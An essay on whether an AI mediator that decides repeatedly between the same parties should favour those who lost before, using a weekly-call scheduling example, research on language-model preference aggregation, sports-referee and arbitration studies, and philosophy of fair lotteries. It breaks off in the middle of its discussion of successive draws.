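# Should an AI Mediator Compensate a Party That Lost Out Earlier?

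## AI systems that decide between the same parties again and again

An AI mediator is an AI system that proposes or makes decisions between parties, which are the people, groups or software agents whose interests the decision affects. Lawyers use the word "mediator" more narrowly. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) defines mediation as a neutral outsider helping disputants reach an agreement without imposing one. The wider sense also covers an arbitrator whose decision is binding and a scheduler that divides machine time, because they too can decide repeatedly between the same parties. Unlike a one-off decision, repeated decisions raise the question of whether the mediator should favour a party that came off worse last time.

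Most friends choosing a film would agree that whoever gave way last week should pick tonight. But a judge should not rule for a tenant in March because the landlord won in February. AI systems now do both kinds of work, and the published designs carry over very little from one decision to the next.

### Disputes, shared assistants and schedulers

Some AI mediators work on disputes. Online platforms for small legal quarrels already use them. Cho and colleagues mention SAMA, an Indian platform that analyses case data, predicts outcomes and suggests resolutions, and +Acordo, a Brazilian one that proposes settlements from the details of a claim. Language models allow the software to join the conversation as well. Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023), in *LLMediator*, built a prototype on GPT-4 that softens angry messages, drafts replies for a human mediator and can, as an experiment, step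 in by itself. For each draft the model receives the ten latest messages and an instruction to stay neutral. A quarrel that the same two people had last year plays no part. (More recently Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, ran an AI facilitator in live three-person discussions and negotiations.)

The missing history hardly matters when a buyer and a seller fall out over one purchase and never meet again. It matters more in disputes between neighbours, within families or at work, where people often have to keep dealing with each other. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as mediators on 972 real cases from published casebooks, and more than half are disputes of these kinds. Even so, the benchmark scores each case on its own, by whether the parties settled, how many turns they took, and how far their attitudes moved.

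Other systems serve several users at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one in which each channel of the workplace chat program Slack has a single Claude assistant that takes requests from anyone there. Administrators define the channels its memory stays within, and can view a log of everything it has done and who asked for it. According to Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack*, the assistant can refer on Thursday to something from Monday's meeting. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that since August 2026 it has also used memory and the wider conversation to decide when to speak up. Such an assistant therefore already holds much of the information needed to record who got their way, although Anthropic offers the memory to save people from explaining their work twice.

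Schedulers divide something that several users need, such as computing capacity, by following a rule, which takes no language model. *Credit Fairness* (2026) gives a small example in which three users each bring one unit of capacity to a common pool in every round. Users 1 and 2 want two units every round. User 3 wants nothing for two rounds and then six units in the third. One well-studied rule, of a kind the paper calls "memoryless", shares out the pool afresh each round and lends idle capacity to whoever can use it. Users 1 and 2 therefore get 1.5 units each in the first two rounds. In the third round, all three users want more than one unit and get one each. Each user asked for six units over the three rounds, but users 1 and 2 finish with four each, while user 3, who lent out two units and might have expected some priority in return, finishes with one.

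### Proposing, ruling and sharing out

Westermann and colleagues use as their demonstration a dispute between John and Jane over a broken camera. John asks why he should be liable when the postal service was clearly at fault. A mediator could propose that they split the price without taking a view on who was at fault, and either of them could refuse.

A mediator could also rule on who is right, for example by deciding whether John packed the camera properly and who bears the risk once a parcel is in the post. These questions have right answers, or at least better and worse ones, and the answers do not depend on whether John lost an argument about a bicycle in the spring.

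Sometimes nobody has done anything wrong and there is just a benefit to share out. If two housemates both want the car on Saturday and neither has a better claim to it, it seems natural to ask who had it last Saturday. Compensation is therefore easiest to defend when a mediator shares out a benefit and hardest when it rules on who is right. A proposed settlement is an awkward case because it can involve some of each. Jane might accept half the price partly because she thinks she is half to blame and partly because John gave way last time.

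It also matters whether the mediator's decisions are binding. A party that can refuse a proposal has some protection against a mediator that keeps siding with the other party, but a party bound by the outcome has only whatever protection the mediator's rule provides.

### A weekly call between London and Sydney

An AI assistant sets the time of a weekly call for five colleagues, three in London and two in Sydney. Their other commitments leave only two slots. In the northern winter, when Sydney is eleven hours ahead, one slot is 10 a.m. in London and 9 p.m. in Sydney, and the other is 9 a.m. in Sydney and 10 p.m. the previous day in London. The assistant holds a vote every week, and the slot that suits London always wins by three to two.

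To put numbers on it, suppose that everyone rates a morning call 8 out of 10 and a late-evening call 3.

| Time of the call | Each of 3 in London | Each of 2 in Sydney | Sum of all five ratings | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London time | 8 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Sydney time | 3 | 8 | 25 | 3 |

Each colleague is a *party*, and each week's decision is a *round*. Treating the two offices as the parties instead would change the result of a vote, because the two offices would tie, whereas a vote among the five people has a winner.

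A *loss* is the amount by which a party's outcome in a round falls short of a *baseline*, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. Each Sydney colleague loses 5 points a week (8 minus 3) if the baseline is the option they prefer. They lose 2.5 if it is an equal share, which is the 5.5 points a week that everyone would average if the two times took turns. After ten weeks, each Sydney colleague has lost 50 points by the first baseline and 25 by the second. The London colleagues have lost nothing by either.

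*Compensation* means favouring a party in a later round because it lost in an earlier one. The assistant compensates Sydney if it chooses the Sydney time in week two because Sydney lost in week one, but this lowers the sum of that week's ratings from 30 to 25.

*Redress* is broader than compensation. Suppose that in week one the assistant misread a London colleague's vote for the Sydney time, which should have won. If somebody notices early enough, the assistant can reverse the decision and move the call. If not, the company might pay the Sydney colleagues something for the lost evening, or the assistant might give them the next call. All of these are redress, but only the last is compensation, and only that option makes the London colleagues give up a later round they would otherwise have won.

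### What current designs do with the past

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, set out what an assistant with several users is supposed to maximise. Each user i has a utility function Uᵢ, which gives a number for how well an action serves that user, and a weight wᵢ. Among the actions that the rules permit (an action may not, for example, reveal one user's private information to another without authorisation), the agent should choose the action a with the highest value of

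w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a).

Yang and colleagues give each user an "externally specified priority weight", which they fix before their tests instead of having the model learn it. A chief executive outranks an engineer when instructions conflict, while everyone counts equally when the task is to arrange a meeting. A user's weight does not depend on how that user fared before in either case.

With equal weights, this formula picks the London time for the weekly call, 30 to 25. The Sydney time would win only if each Sydney colleague's weight were more than one and a half times each London colleague's. Someone could raise the Sydney weights after every loss until that happened, as certain voting rules do, but Yang and colleagues leave weights that vary by user or task to future work. Their meeting test counts a meeting as a success if every required attendee can make the slot, so it does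 not measure who keeps getting the inconvenient times.

Even on that easier task, the best of the 26 models that Yang and colleagues tested succeeded only 80.1% of the time. When they reran the task on four of the models with the same calendars but a single organiser answering for everybody, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of separate people. That is a reason not to rely on a language model to reconstruct a six-month record of losses from old messages, though an ordinary database could easily hold such a record.

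Often someone gives the assistant a list of preferences and asks it to choose, without supplying a formula. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) studied how language models choose in that case in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* They invented 1,500 groups of four people with random ratings for 25, 50 or 75 items, asked four small open models for a top ten, and compared the answers with the lists that standard rules produce. One rule adds up everyone's ratings. Another, least misery, judges each item by the lowest rating anyone gives it, and a third, most pleasure, by the highest. Llama, Mistral and Phi mostly chose as if they were adding up the ratings, while Gemma's choices were closer to those of most pleasure.

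The margins were narrow. On 25 items, Llama's lists scored 0.92 for similarity to the adding-up rule, where 1 is a perfect match. They also scored 0.82 for similarity to the least-misery rule, and a list in random order scored 0.67. The rules overlap on so many items that this experimental design cannot sharply distinguish between them.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, distinguished adding up from least misery by concentrating on cases where they choose different options. In one case, the first user rates option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rates C at 9 and D at 4. Adding up selects C, by 10 to 8. Least misery selects D, because its lowest rating is 4 and C's is 1. Du gave newer models 600 such conflicts with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings, without telling them which rule to use. The percentages below show how often their choices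 matched adding up.

| Model | Invented ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% |

So the 2025 finding does not apply to every newer model, and one can't assume that an assistant without instructions decides by adding up the users' preferences. All three models settled on an option without asking in 93 to 98% of these conflicts, even though the result depended on which rule they used. When the users said that they wanted to decide for themselves how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked.

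Adding up the ratings looks even-handed because each one counts equally. Unlike a majority vote, it also reflects how strongly people feel. If the late call bothered the Sydney colleagues more than one and a half times as much as the London ones, the sum would favour Sydney. But when both sides care equally, the larger side has the larger sum. The sum depends only on the current week's ratings, so the same ratings always give the same decision. The eleventh decision is therefore the same as the first, even though after ten weeks each London colleague has 80 points and each Sydney colleague has 30.

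The same people lose repeatedly only when the division between the parties is lasting, as it is with the five colleagues' time zones. If the colleagues instead voted on a different matter every week, with different people in the minority each time, adding up their preferences would spread the losses around without anyone keeping track of them.

Least misery doesn't help either if the assistant applies it one week at a time. The lowest rating is 3 for both slots, so they tie, and an assistant that always breaks ties the same way will keep the same people up late every week. The result changes if the assistant applies the rule to running totals. After one call at the London time, the totals are 8 and 3. A second would make them 16 and 6, while a call at the Sydney time would bring everyone to 11, so the assistant would choose the Sydney time.

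The person who words the request may unintentionally set the period over which the AI judges fairness. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that when language models judge how to divide goods, the fairness criterion they apply depends mostly on what the question asks them to decide. An assistant told every Monday to find the best time for this week's call may well consider only that week.

A few designs do take account of the past. The later *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) lists several group-choice rules, including one under which members pick items in turn, which is about the simplest way to take account of earlier choices. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing a recommendation system in which separate software agents represent travellers, hotels and local residents. The system would keep fairness statistics for each agent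 from one query to the next, call on an agent when its fairness score had fallen too low, and sometimes skip an agent whose aims recent recommendations had consistently met. Forster and colleagues have not yet tested this proposal.

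## Which earlier losses call for redress

After ten weeks of calls at the London time, most people would probably feel that the next call should be at the Sydney time. The argument behind that feeling has five premises.

1. The parties have equal claims on the mediator's decisions.
2. An earlier decision left one party's claim less satisfied than the others', for no reason that bears on what that party was owed.
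3. Fairness is a matter of the whole series of decisions, and not of each decision alone.
4. Favouring that party now would even things out at an acceptable cost to the others.
5. The mediator has the authority to do this.

If all five premises are true, the mediator should favour the party that lost. Later sections test premises 3 to 5. Premises 1 and 2 determine which losses count, and they exclude many of them.

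A *claim* is a reason, owed to a party, to give that party a good. If a company promises its staff lunch, an employee has a claim to a sandwich and a hungry passer-by does not, even if the passer-by would enjoy it much more. Fairness depends on how fully each party's claims are satisfied compared with the others', so an outcome can be unfair even when it produces the most benefit overall.

Premise 1 is plausible for the weekly call if the five colleagues do the same work and none of them agreed to evening hours when taking the job. It fails for two housemates who share a car if one of them paid for two-thirds of it, but the argument still works if "equal" is replaced with "in proportion to what each paid". The argument fails in a dispute over who owns a bicycle, because only one party has any claim to it.

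Premise 2 depends on the difference between a reason for a decision and a reason that bears on what a party was owed. Suppose two employees want the last place at a conference and an assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The toss is a good reason for choosing one of them, but it has nothing to do with what either was owed. If the assistant instead chooses the employee whose manager had promised her the place, the promise does bear on what she was owed.

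### Outvoted or unlucky

The two Sydney colleagues lose the vote because London has three people. The London time suits more of the team, which is a reason to choose it, but London's larger numbers don't weaken the Sydney colleagues' claim to a free evening, so premise 2 seems to hold. The obvious reply is that each of them was owed an equal vote and had one every week, and that people who lose an election don't usually expect to be given the next one.

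Lani Guinier, an American voting-rights lawyer, wanted majorities and minorities to share power by "taking turns" on particular issues. The majority would still win most of the time, but the minority could count on some victories. Briffault (1995), in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy*, found her remedy for legislatures unsatisfactory but accepted the complaint behind it. On this view, majority rule is legitimate because everyone has an equal opportunity to be in the majority, and a deep and lasting division can take that opportunity away from some people altogether. Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, goes further, arguing that the majoritarian view of democracy conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power people have simply by being more numerous.

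Whether earlier losses call for redress depends a good deal on their pattern. A colleague who loses one vote on where to have lunch had a real chance of winning it and may well win the next, so an equal vote gave her what she was owed. The Sydney colleagues' votes can't change anything while the team and its preferences stay the same, so Premise 2 is true of them but not of her.

What the vote is about also matters. If five engineers vote three to two that a bridge can carry lorries, the two who disagreed have no claim to win the vote on the next bridge, because they were giving an opinion about the bridge and not asking for a share of anything.

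Briffault's doubts about Guinier's remedy apply to mediators too. Guinier presented her proposal as a change of procedure that did not depend on the substance of what a legislature decided, and Briffault was not persuaded. To assure a minority of some victories, somebody has to decide what counts as a victory, and whether a new park makes up for a lost vote on taxes. The weekly call avoids this difficulty because the choice is always between the same two slots. A household assistant that decides about meals, holidays and the heating would have to compare a loss on one with a win on another.

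The employee who loses the coin toss for the conference place seems to satisfy both premises, because her claim was as good as her colleague's and she lost only by chance. The next section covers the dispute over whether the equal chance already gave her everything she was owed.

### The mediator's own mistakes

Ana books a laboratory's microscope for Tuesday, but the AI scheduler misreads the date and gives Ben the Tuesday slot. Premise 2 is true here because the misread date doesn't affect what Ana was owed.

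If somebody notices on Monday, the scheduler should give Ana her Tuesday back rather than promise her priority next week. She gets what she was entitled to, nobody has to work out how much priority a lost Tuesday is worth, and Ben gives up only a slot he should not have had.

If nobody notices until Wednesday, the laboratory can only pay for time elsewhere or give Ana a later slot, and either should be proportionate to the slot she lost. A later slot should ideally come from Ben. He did nothing wrong, but he gained a slot at her expense, so it is easier to ask him than a third user who gained nothing.

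Compensation makes much less sense if the mistake was about who was right. Suppose the mediator wrongly finds that Ana broke a lens and makes her pay for it. It should withdraw the finding and refund her. If it instead blames Ben next month for a scratch he didn't cause, their losses may be equal, but the mediator has made a second false finding and left the first on Ana's record.

Getting an AI system's mistakes corrected can be hard. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the organisations behind them. Some challenges brought restitution for individuals, some changed the system or the policy around it, and others achieved little or nothing. The organisations often denied responsibility or played down the harm, and the victories were often partial or reversible. In one well-known case, British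 students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend. A student given the wrong grade needs it corrected, because generous marking in a later exam would come too late for the university place and would not help the other students affected by the same fault.

### Weak cases and free choices

Tom believes he owns a strip of land by the fence. The mediator reads the deeds, finds that the strip belongs to Tom's neighbour Priya, and rules for her. In the autumn, Tom and Priya have another dispute, over who must pay to remove a fallen tree.

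Tom's defeat in the first dispute should not affect the second, because neither premise holds. He and Priya did not have equal claims to the strip, and he lost for the same reason that determined what he was owed. He lost something relative to the outcome he preferred, but none of his claims went unsatisfied. He and Priya did have equal claims to a careful hearing, and he got one.

If Tom loses ten such disputes in a row, he may be bringing bad cases or the mediator may be biased against him. His record is a good reason to check the ten decisions. Any wrong ones should be corrected. If all ten were correct, his losses don't strengthen his claim to win the eleventh.

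A party can lose every dispute for a good reason and still have a claim to redress, because the losses together may deprive them of a share they are entitled to. Suppose two housemates own a car in equal shares. One wants it on Saturday to take her mother to hospital, the other wants to go to the beach, and the mediator sensibly gives it to the first. The second has no complaint about one Saturday. But if the hospital trips take up every Saturday for a year, and Saturday is the only day either of them can drive, he has paid for half a car and never used it. He was entitled to half the use of the car, not to any particular Saturday, so he still has that claim even if there was a good reason for each week's decision.

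A party that chooses to lose usually has no claim to redress either. If one of the Sydney colleagues likes to keep her mornings free and asks for the late call, nobody owes her anything for it. (An assistant that assumed everyone hates evenings would wrongly record a loss every week.)

But people who give way don't always mean to do so for good. The friend who freely let the others choose last week's film still has a good case for choosing tonight's, because they all understood that the favour would be returned. In the computing pool described earlier, the user who lent out two idle units may have had the same understanding, or may just have had no use for them. A mediator can avoid guessing by asking, when a party gives way, whether it expects a turn later. It should also be a little suspicious of sacrifices that junior staff offer while their manager is in the conversation.

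### When judges of merit even things out

Sport offers plenty of evidence of what happens when people who should decide on the merits are influenced by who lost earlier. In football, the referee awards a penalty, a close-range shot with only the goalkeeper to beat, when a defender commits a foul in the area around his own goal. The referee is supposed to judge each incident by itself. After a match between Juventus and Bologna in August 2023, Bologna's team manager asked the referee why his side had not had a penalty. The referee answered that he had earlier refused one to Juventus, according to an Italian newspaper report recounted in *Inequity Aversion in Subjective Evaluations* (Morabito and Scoppa, 2024).

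According to *Do decision factors affect penalty awards in football?* (Mather, 2016), Wolf Schwarz looked for this habit in 12,902 matches, with 3,723 penalties, over some forty years of Germany's top league, the Bundesliga. Exactly two penalties were awarded in 441 of the matches, which is more than chance would produce, and more of those matches than expected by chance had one penalty for each team. Home teams received 70.6% of all penalties, so they should have received about the same share of second penalties if the first made no difference to the second. *Football referees are unfair when awarding penalty kicks* (Olson, 2014) gives the actual shares.

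| First penalty of the match | Second penalty went to the home team |
|---|---|
| To the away team | 92.5% |
| To the home team | 52% |
| To the home team, which scored | 46.5% |
| To the home team, which missed | 68.4% |

The referees may not be responsible for all of this. A team that has just gone a goal down attacks more, spends more time near the other goal, and so has more chances to win a penalty. Mather considers this explanation but counters that the evening out appeared only when the first penalty was scored. But the explanation predicts exactly that, since a missed penalty leaves the score unchanged and gives neither team a new reason to attack. A referee who felt bad only about penalties that led to a goal would produce the same pattern, so we can't use the Bundesliga percentages to distinguish between the two explanations.

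Morabito and Scoppa had enough data to take the score into account. They used 21,420 matches played between 2012 and 2024 in the top leagues of England, Spain, Germany, Italy and France, and divided each match into 100 slices of about a minute. For each slice, they estimated how the chance of a penalty depended on the penalties the referee had already given. They controlled for the score, each team's shots and the strength of the teams, and in most versions also for fouls.

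Home teams average 0.18 penalties per match. After a home team is awarded one, its chance of another, scaled to a whole match, falls by 2.4 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on which other factors the calculation allows for. That is roughly an eighth to a third of the usual chance. If the away team has been awarded one, the home team's chance rises by 3.8 to 5.3 points. Away teams average 0.13 penalties per match. Their chance of a second penalty falls by 1.2 to 4.9 points, although the smallest of those estimates could be random variation. After a penalty to the home team, the away team's chance rises by 2.2 to 3.2 points. Red and yellow cards follow a similar pattern.

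These controls could have missed some changes in play. For example, defenders who have just conceded a penalty may tackle more carefully near their own goal, which a count of all fouls would only partly capture. A generally rough match is a poor explanation because it should raise both teams' chances of a penalty, whereas the team that has already had one becomes less likely to get another. Crowd pressure doesn't explain this drop either. In matches played without spectators during the pandemic, a one-penalty lead lowered the home team's chance of another by 8.3 points, compared with 5.5 points when spectators were present.

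Plessner and Betsch (2001), in *Sequential effects in important sport-decisions*, asked 115 referees and players to rule on the same 20 video scenes from a real match, so their decisions could not affect how the players behaved next. Three scenes showed possible penalties, the first two for one team and the third for the other. Participants who had given the first team a penalty were less likely to give it a second, and more likely to give one to its opponents. However, people watching a video are under less pressure than a referee on the pitch.

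Morabito and Scoppa also offer a simple model of how a wish to treat both teams equally would distort decisions. Let c be a referee's loss from making a wrong call, and d the discomfort of leaving one team a penalty ahead. A referee who cared only about being right would award a penalty whenever a foul was more than 50% likely. With the discomfort included, the first penalty of the match needs a probability above (c + d)/2c. After that, a penalty for the other team would even things up, so it needs only (c − d)/2c. If being two penalties ahead feels four times as bad as being one ahead, a second penalty for the same team needs (c + 3d)/2c.

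With c at 10 and d at 2, those thresholds are 60%, 40% and 80%. Once a team has had a penalty, it doesn't get another for an incident that is 70% likely to have been a foul, but its opponents get one for an incident that is 45% likely, even though their case is weaker.

People also even out their decisions for reasons other than fairness. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The applicants had no connection with each other, so a rejection did not compensate anyone. Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that judges wrongly expect a run of similar cases to break, so after approving one applicant they expect the next to have a weaker case. They estimate that about 2% of the asylum decisions would have gone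 the other way if the previous decision had been different. The same error may partly explain why football referees even out their decisions.

Guilt can also prompt a "makeup call", in which someone who has made a bad decision later favours the party it harmed. In one experiment from *Makeup Calls in Organizations* (Thornton-Lugo, McCarter and colleagues, 2023), one student guessed whether a jar held more or fewer than 300 objects and another judged the guess. Although the judges earned raffle tickets for being right, those who learned that they had made a mistake sided with their partners more often afterwards, and the guiltier they felt, the more likely they were to do so. Hyde and Thornton-Lugo (2022) describe the experiment for general readers in *Two wrongs trying to make a right*.

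Judges in the experiment made fewer makeup calls when more was at stake, and so did umpires in baseball playoff games. Perhaps they did not think they could defend such a call if it decided the result. People are also reluctant to talk about their mistakes. When the researchers asked managers to recall either a decision or a bad call, far fewer would admit to a bad call. A makeup call lets someone ease a guilty conscience without admitting the mistake, which they would have to do to correct the original decision.

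Somebody else may also end up paying. Hyde and Thornton-Lugo report that financial analysts whose forecasts had greatly overestimated a company's earnings were 73% more likely to upgrade their recommendation of its shares afterwards. They interpret the upgrade as an attempt to make up for the damage that the missed forecast did to the share price. If so, investors who follow the advice bear the cost. (An analyst might also honestly think that the shares had fallen too far.)

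The designers of an AI mediator can withhold the record of who won earlier from the part of the system that rules on disputes. This is an advantage over a human referee, who can't forget the first half of a game. The model in the LLMediator prototype already sees only recent messages, though for a different reason.

### What Wisconsin's teachers and school boards learned

A mediator can withhold the list of winners and still share its reasoning. If it reads the deeds one way in March, it should read them the same way in October, and the parties can learn from that consistency. Pay disputes between teachers and school districts in Wisconsin are an example of this learning.

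These disputes could go to final-offer arbitration. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Dispute Resolution Procedures for Municipal Employees* explains that each side submits a single offer covering everything in dispute, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. The Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission's *Interest Award Summaries 1989-90* includes a 1989 case from the small Prentice School District. The union asked for a 5.6% rise in each of two years, arguing that Prentice's teachers were among the worst paid in the state and that the district struggled to attract and keep staff. The district wanted employees to start paying $10 a month towards their health insurance. The arbitrator chose the union's offer.

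An arbitrator who behaved like the football referees would tend to side with the district next time, and both sides would bargain with that in mind. Olson and Rau (1997), in *Learning from the Interest Arbitration Experience*, studied settlements that the two sides in Wisconsin negotiated themselves between 1977 and 1986, in the round after an award. These settlements were higher if the union had won the arbitration than if the employer had. An earlier version, *Negotiated Settlements and Learning From the Arbitration Experience* (1991), reports that the change in the negotiated wage increase from the round before an award to the round after it was about 2 percentage points greater when the union had won.

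Olson and Rau's explanation is that both sides learn from an award what the arbitrator thinks is fair. Suppose the union asks for 8% and the district offers 4%. An arbitrator who picks the offer closer to the figure they consider fair will choose the union's if that figure is above 6%. If the union wins, both sides know the figure was above 6%, and if they expect another arbitrator to judge similarly, the district has good reason to offer more next time. Settlements in the round after an award also varied less and moved towards the wage pattern that arbitrators seemed to consider fair.

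The two sides negotiated these settlements themselves, so the study is better evidence of what they expected from arbitrators than of what arbitrators later did. But if they had expected the loser to get the next award, a union victory should have been followed by lower settlements. An award can guide later bargaining only if it depends on the case. If losing improved a party's chances next time, the party would also have a reason to bring a hopeless case now and then in order to lose it.

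*Interest Arbitration* (2014), a guide from the teachers' union Education Minnesota to its local branches, warns that an arbitrator who rules item by item, instead of choosing between whole packages, can "keep score". It therefore recommends listing two years of a salary schedule as one item, so that the arbitrator can't give one year to each side. The guide also warns that either side may regard an award as a loss and try to make up for it in later bargaining. A mediator can't stop a party from doing this by refusing to compensate it.

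### Can a mediator compensate and stay impartial?

Impartiality means giving no party an advantage because of who it is, and compensation looks like such an advantage. A tenant who heard that the mediator "owed the landlord one" would rightly ask for a different mediator. The objection also applies outside disputes. If the assistant suddenly moved the weekly call to suit colleagues in Sydney, those in London might well complain that it had taken sides.

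The usual answer is that a rule is impartial if the mediator announces it in advance and applies it to everyone. Suppose the assistant says in week one that anyone whose running total falls 10 points behind the highest will get their preferred slot the following week, and that otherwise the vote decides. After two calls at the London time, each London colleague has 16 points and each Sydney colleague has 6, so the third call is at the Sydney time. That brings the totals to 19 for London and 14 for Sydney. London wins the fourth vote, the gap returns to 10, and the two times alternate from then on.

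The rule is impartial between London and Sydney because it would protect anyone in Sydney's position. If two people moved from London to Sydney, it would protect the one left in London. The London colleagues can also check whether the assistant is following the rule, which they couldn't do if the assistant simply gave way to Sydney whenever it thought Sydney had suffered enough. Everyone can work out in week one who will benefit, so whether London would agree to the rule is a separate question.

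Even so, a rule that treats everyone alike can be a bad rule. The referees in Morabito and Scoppa's data lean towards the away team after a home penalty and towards the home team after an away penalty, so they are fairly even-handed. A league could turn this habit into an announced rule that no team may have a second penalty until its opponents have had one. The rule would be impartial, but a team fouled twice would still go without a penalty it had earned. A mediator can answer the charge of favouritism by announcing its rule, but the earlier loss must also be relevant to what it is deciding now. Who stayed up late last week is relevant to who should stay up late this week, but Tom's defeat over the strip of land is not relevant to who should pay for the fallen tree.

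## Whether a fair draw uses up the loser's claim

A parent with two children and one treat is in much the same position as the assistant with two employees and one conference place. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a story by the economist Mark Machina about a mother who can't split a treat between Abby and Ben, and would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. She tosses the coin and Abby wins. Ben points out that, by her own account, tossing a coin is better than just giving Abby the treat, so he asks her to toss it again. She tells him that he has had his chance.

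Another economist, Peter Diamond, had earlier used the same preference for a coin toss to criticise an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) explain in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, if it is equally good for Abby or Ben to have the treat, then however the coin lands, the result is as good as if the mother had picked Abby without a toss. Anyone who judges a choice only by how good its results are must therefore rate the toss no higher than picking Abby. But Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

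The toss is fair *ex ante*, because the children have equal chances beforehand, but not *ex post*, because afterwards one child has a treat and the other has nothing. If Ben was owed only an equal chance, he has no complaint when the next treat arrives. If he was owed more, he may have a claim to redress even though nobody did anything wrong.

### Why the mother can refuse a second toss

Ben assumes that his mother should consider only what can still happen. There is still one treat, two children still want it, and she still has a coin, so whatever justified the first toss should also justify a second.

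But the first toss has already given each child a chance, and a second would change those chances. If the mother tosses again only when Ben loses, Abby has to win twice to get the treat. Her chance is a half times a half, or one quarter, and Ben's is three quarters. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, conclude that tossing again would spoil the equal treatment that the first toss was meant to provide. Another possible reason they mention for not tossing again is that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won it.

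The mother could promise to toss the coin again, whichever child lost. That would make the chances equal again, but the loser of the second toss could ask for a third with just as good an argument. A toss gives someone a chance only if people act on the result.

So the mother is consistent. She would rather give Abby the treat after a fair toss than on a whim, and she can hold that preference both before and after the coin lands.

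Now suppose a second treat arrives next week. Abby won the first treat, so she has no special right to the second. Giving it to Ben leaves the children's chances equal, as long as his mother would have given it to Abby if Abby had lost. In that case, before the first toss, each child was certain to get one treat and had an equal chance of getting it this week or next.

She does have to apply the same rule to both. If she gives Ben the second treat when he loses but tosses a coin for it when Abby loses, perhaps because Ben sulks more, Ben can expect 1.25 treats over the two weeks and Abby only 0.75. "You had your chance" is a good reply when Ben asks for another chance at the same treat, but it doesn't settle who should have the next one.

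### What a chance is worth to someone who loses

*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) summarises the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness as the requirement to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. In one of the paper's examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Their claims to repayment are equally strong, so he should repay the same fraction of each debt, giving Abram 10 and Benvolio 30.

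A treat that can't be split is a harder case. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness is purely comparative for Broome, so the mother would be perfectly fair to the children if she threw the treat away. She shouldn't, because it is also good for somebody to enjoy it, and Broome allows that benefit to outweigh some unfairness. A draw is the second-fairest option, since it gives the children equal chances but still leaves them with unequal results.

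Broome describes the chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of each person's claim. He adds that it achieves only a partial equality and that some unfairness is inevitable. After the toss, Abby has had a chance and a treat, whereas Ben has had only a chance. But this unfairness was inevitable only because there was one treat, and the mother can remove it if she has a second. Broome's theory therefore seems to support giving the second treat to Ben, provided that both treats count towards the same claim.

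Broome would weigh the fairness of the chances against the fairness of the results. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, thinks chances should count only after we have made the results as fair as possible. On this view, if the mother can make sure each child gets one treat, she shouldn't hold a second toss and risk one child getting both.

Lazenby thinks that a losing chance is worth something, and that past chances matter when we decide who gets the next one. Suppose a cousin missed the first toss but is back for the second treat. Neither Ben nor the cousin has had a treat, but Ben has had a chance at one, which on Lazenby's view is a reason to give the next chance to the cousin. A mediator that recorded only who had won would miss this difference. Abby and Ben had equal chances, so their past chances give no reason to favor either of them.

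Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that the loser of a draw has received anything. He asks you to imagine that you have lost a coin toss for your rescue, then hear that the authorities may declare it invalid and hold another draw in which your chance is lower. You would surely want the new draw, however small the chance. It would be odd to complain of losing the 50% chance you thought you had already received.

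He compares chances to can openers. If several hungry people are about to draw lots for one can of food, each has a reason to want a can opener, but those who lose are no better fed for having one. Similarly, a chance is worth wanting because it might lead to the good, but it is no use to the losers after the draw.

Henning argues against the idea that we have a duty to hold lotteries, and he doesn't argue for compensation. But if he is right, the coin toss can't have used up Ben's claim by partly satisfying it. Ben may still have to accept the result for another reason, such as that he agreed to the toss. That agreement would cover only this week's treat, though, so he could honor it without giving up anything next week.

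### Sailors and a single buoy

Philosophers have discussed successive draws mainly through a case that Gerard Vong calls Stormy Seas. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D also fall in, so he has to hold a second draw.

On Broome's original view, as Vong reads it, A's claim has already received its substitute, so A must stay out of the second draw and B, C and D each get a one-third chance. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, agrees with Vong that this is unfair. Over the two draws, A and B each have a one-sixth chance (one half times one third), while C and D each have twice that simply because they fell in later.

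Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, avoids this by distinguishing a *procedural claim*, which is a claim to a fair chance, from a *benefit claim*, which is a claim to the good itself. A fair draw satisfies the loser's procedural claim but leaves the benefit claim as it was. A therefore goes back into the draw, and each of the four sailors gets a one-in-four chance.

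Broome objected that B now has a complaint, because B won the first draw and the captain is ignoring that result. If sailors keep falling in, B could win one draw after another, lose only the last, and drown.

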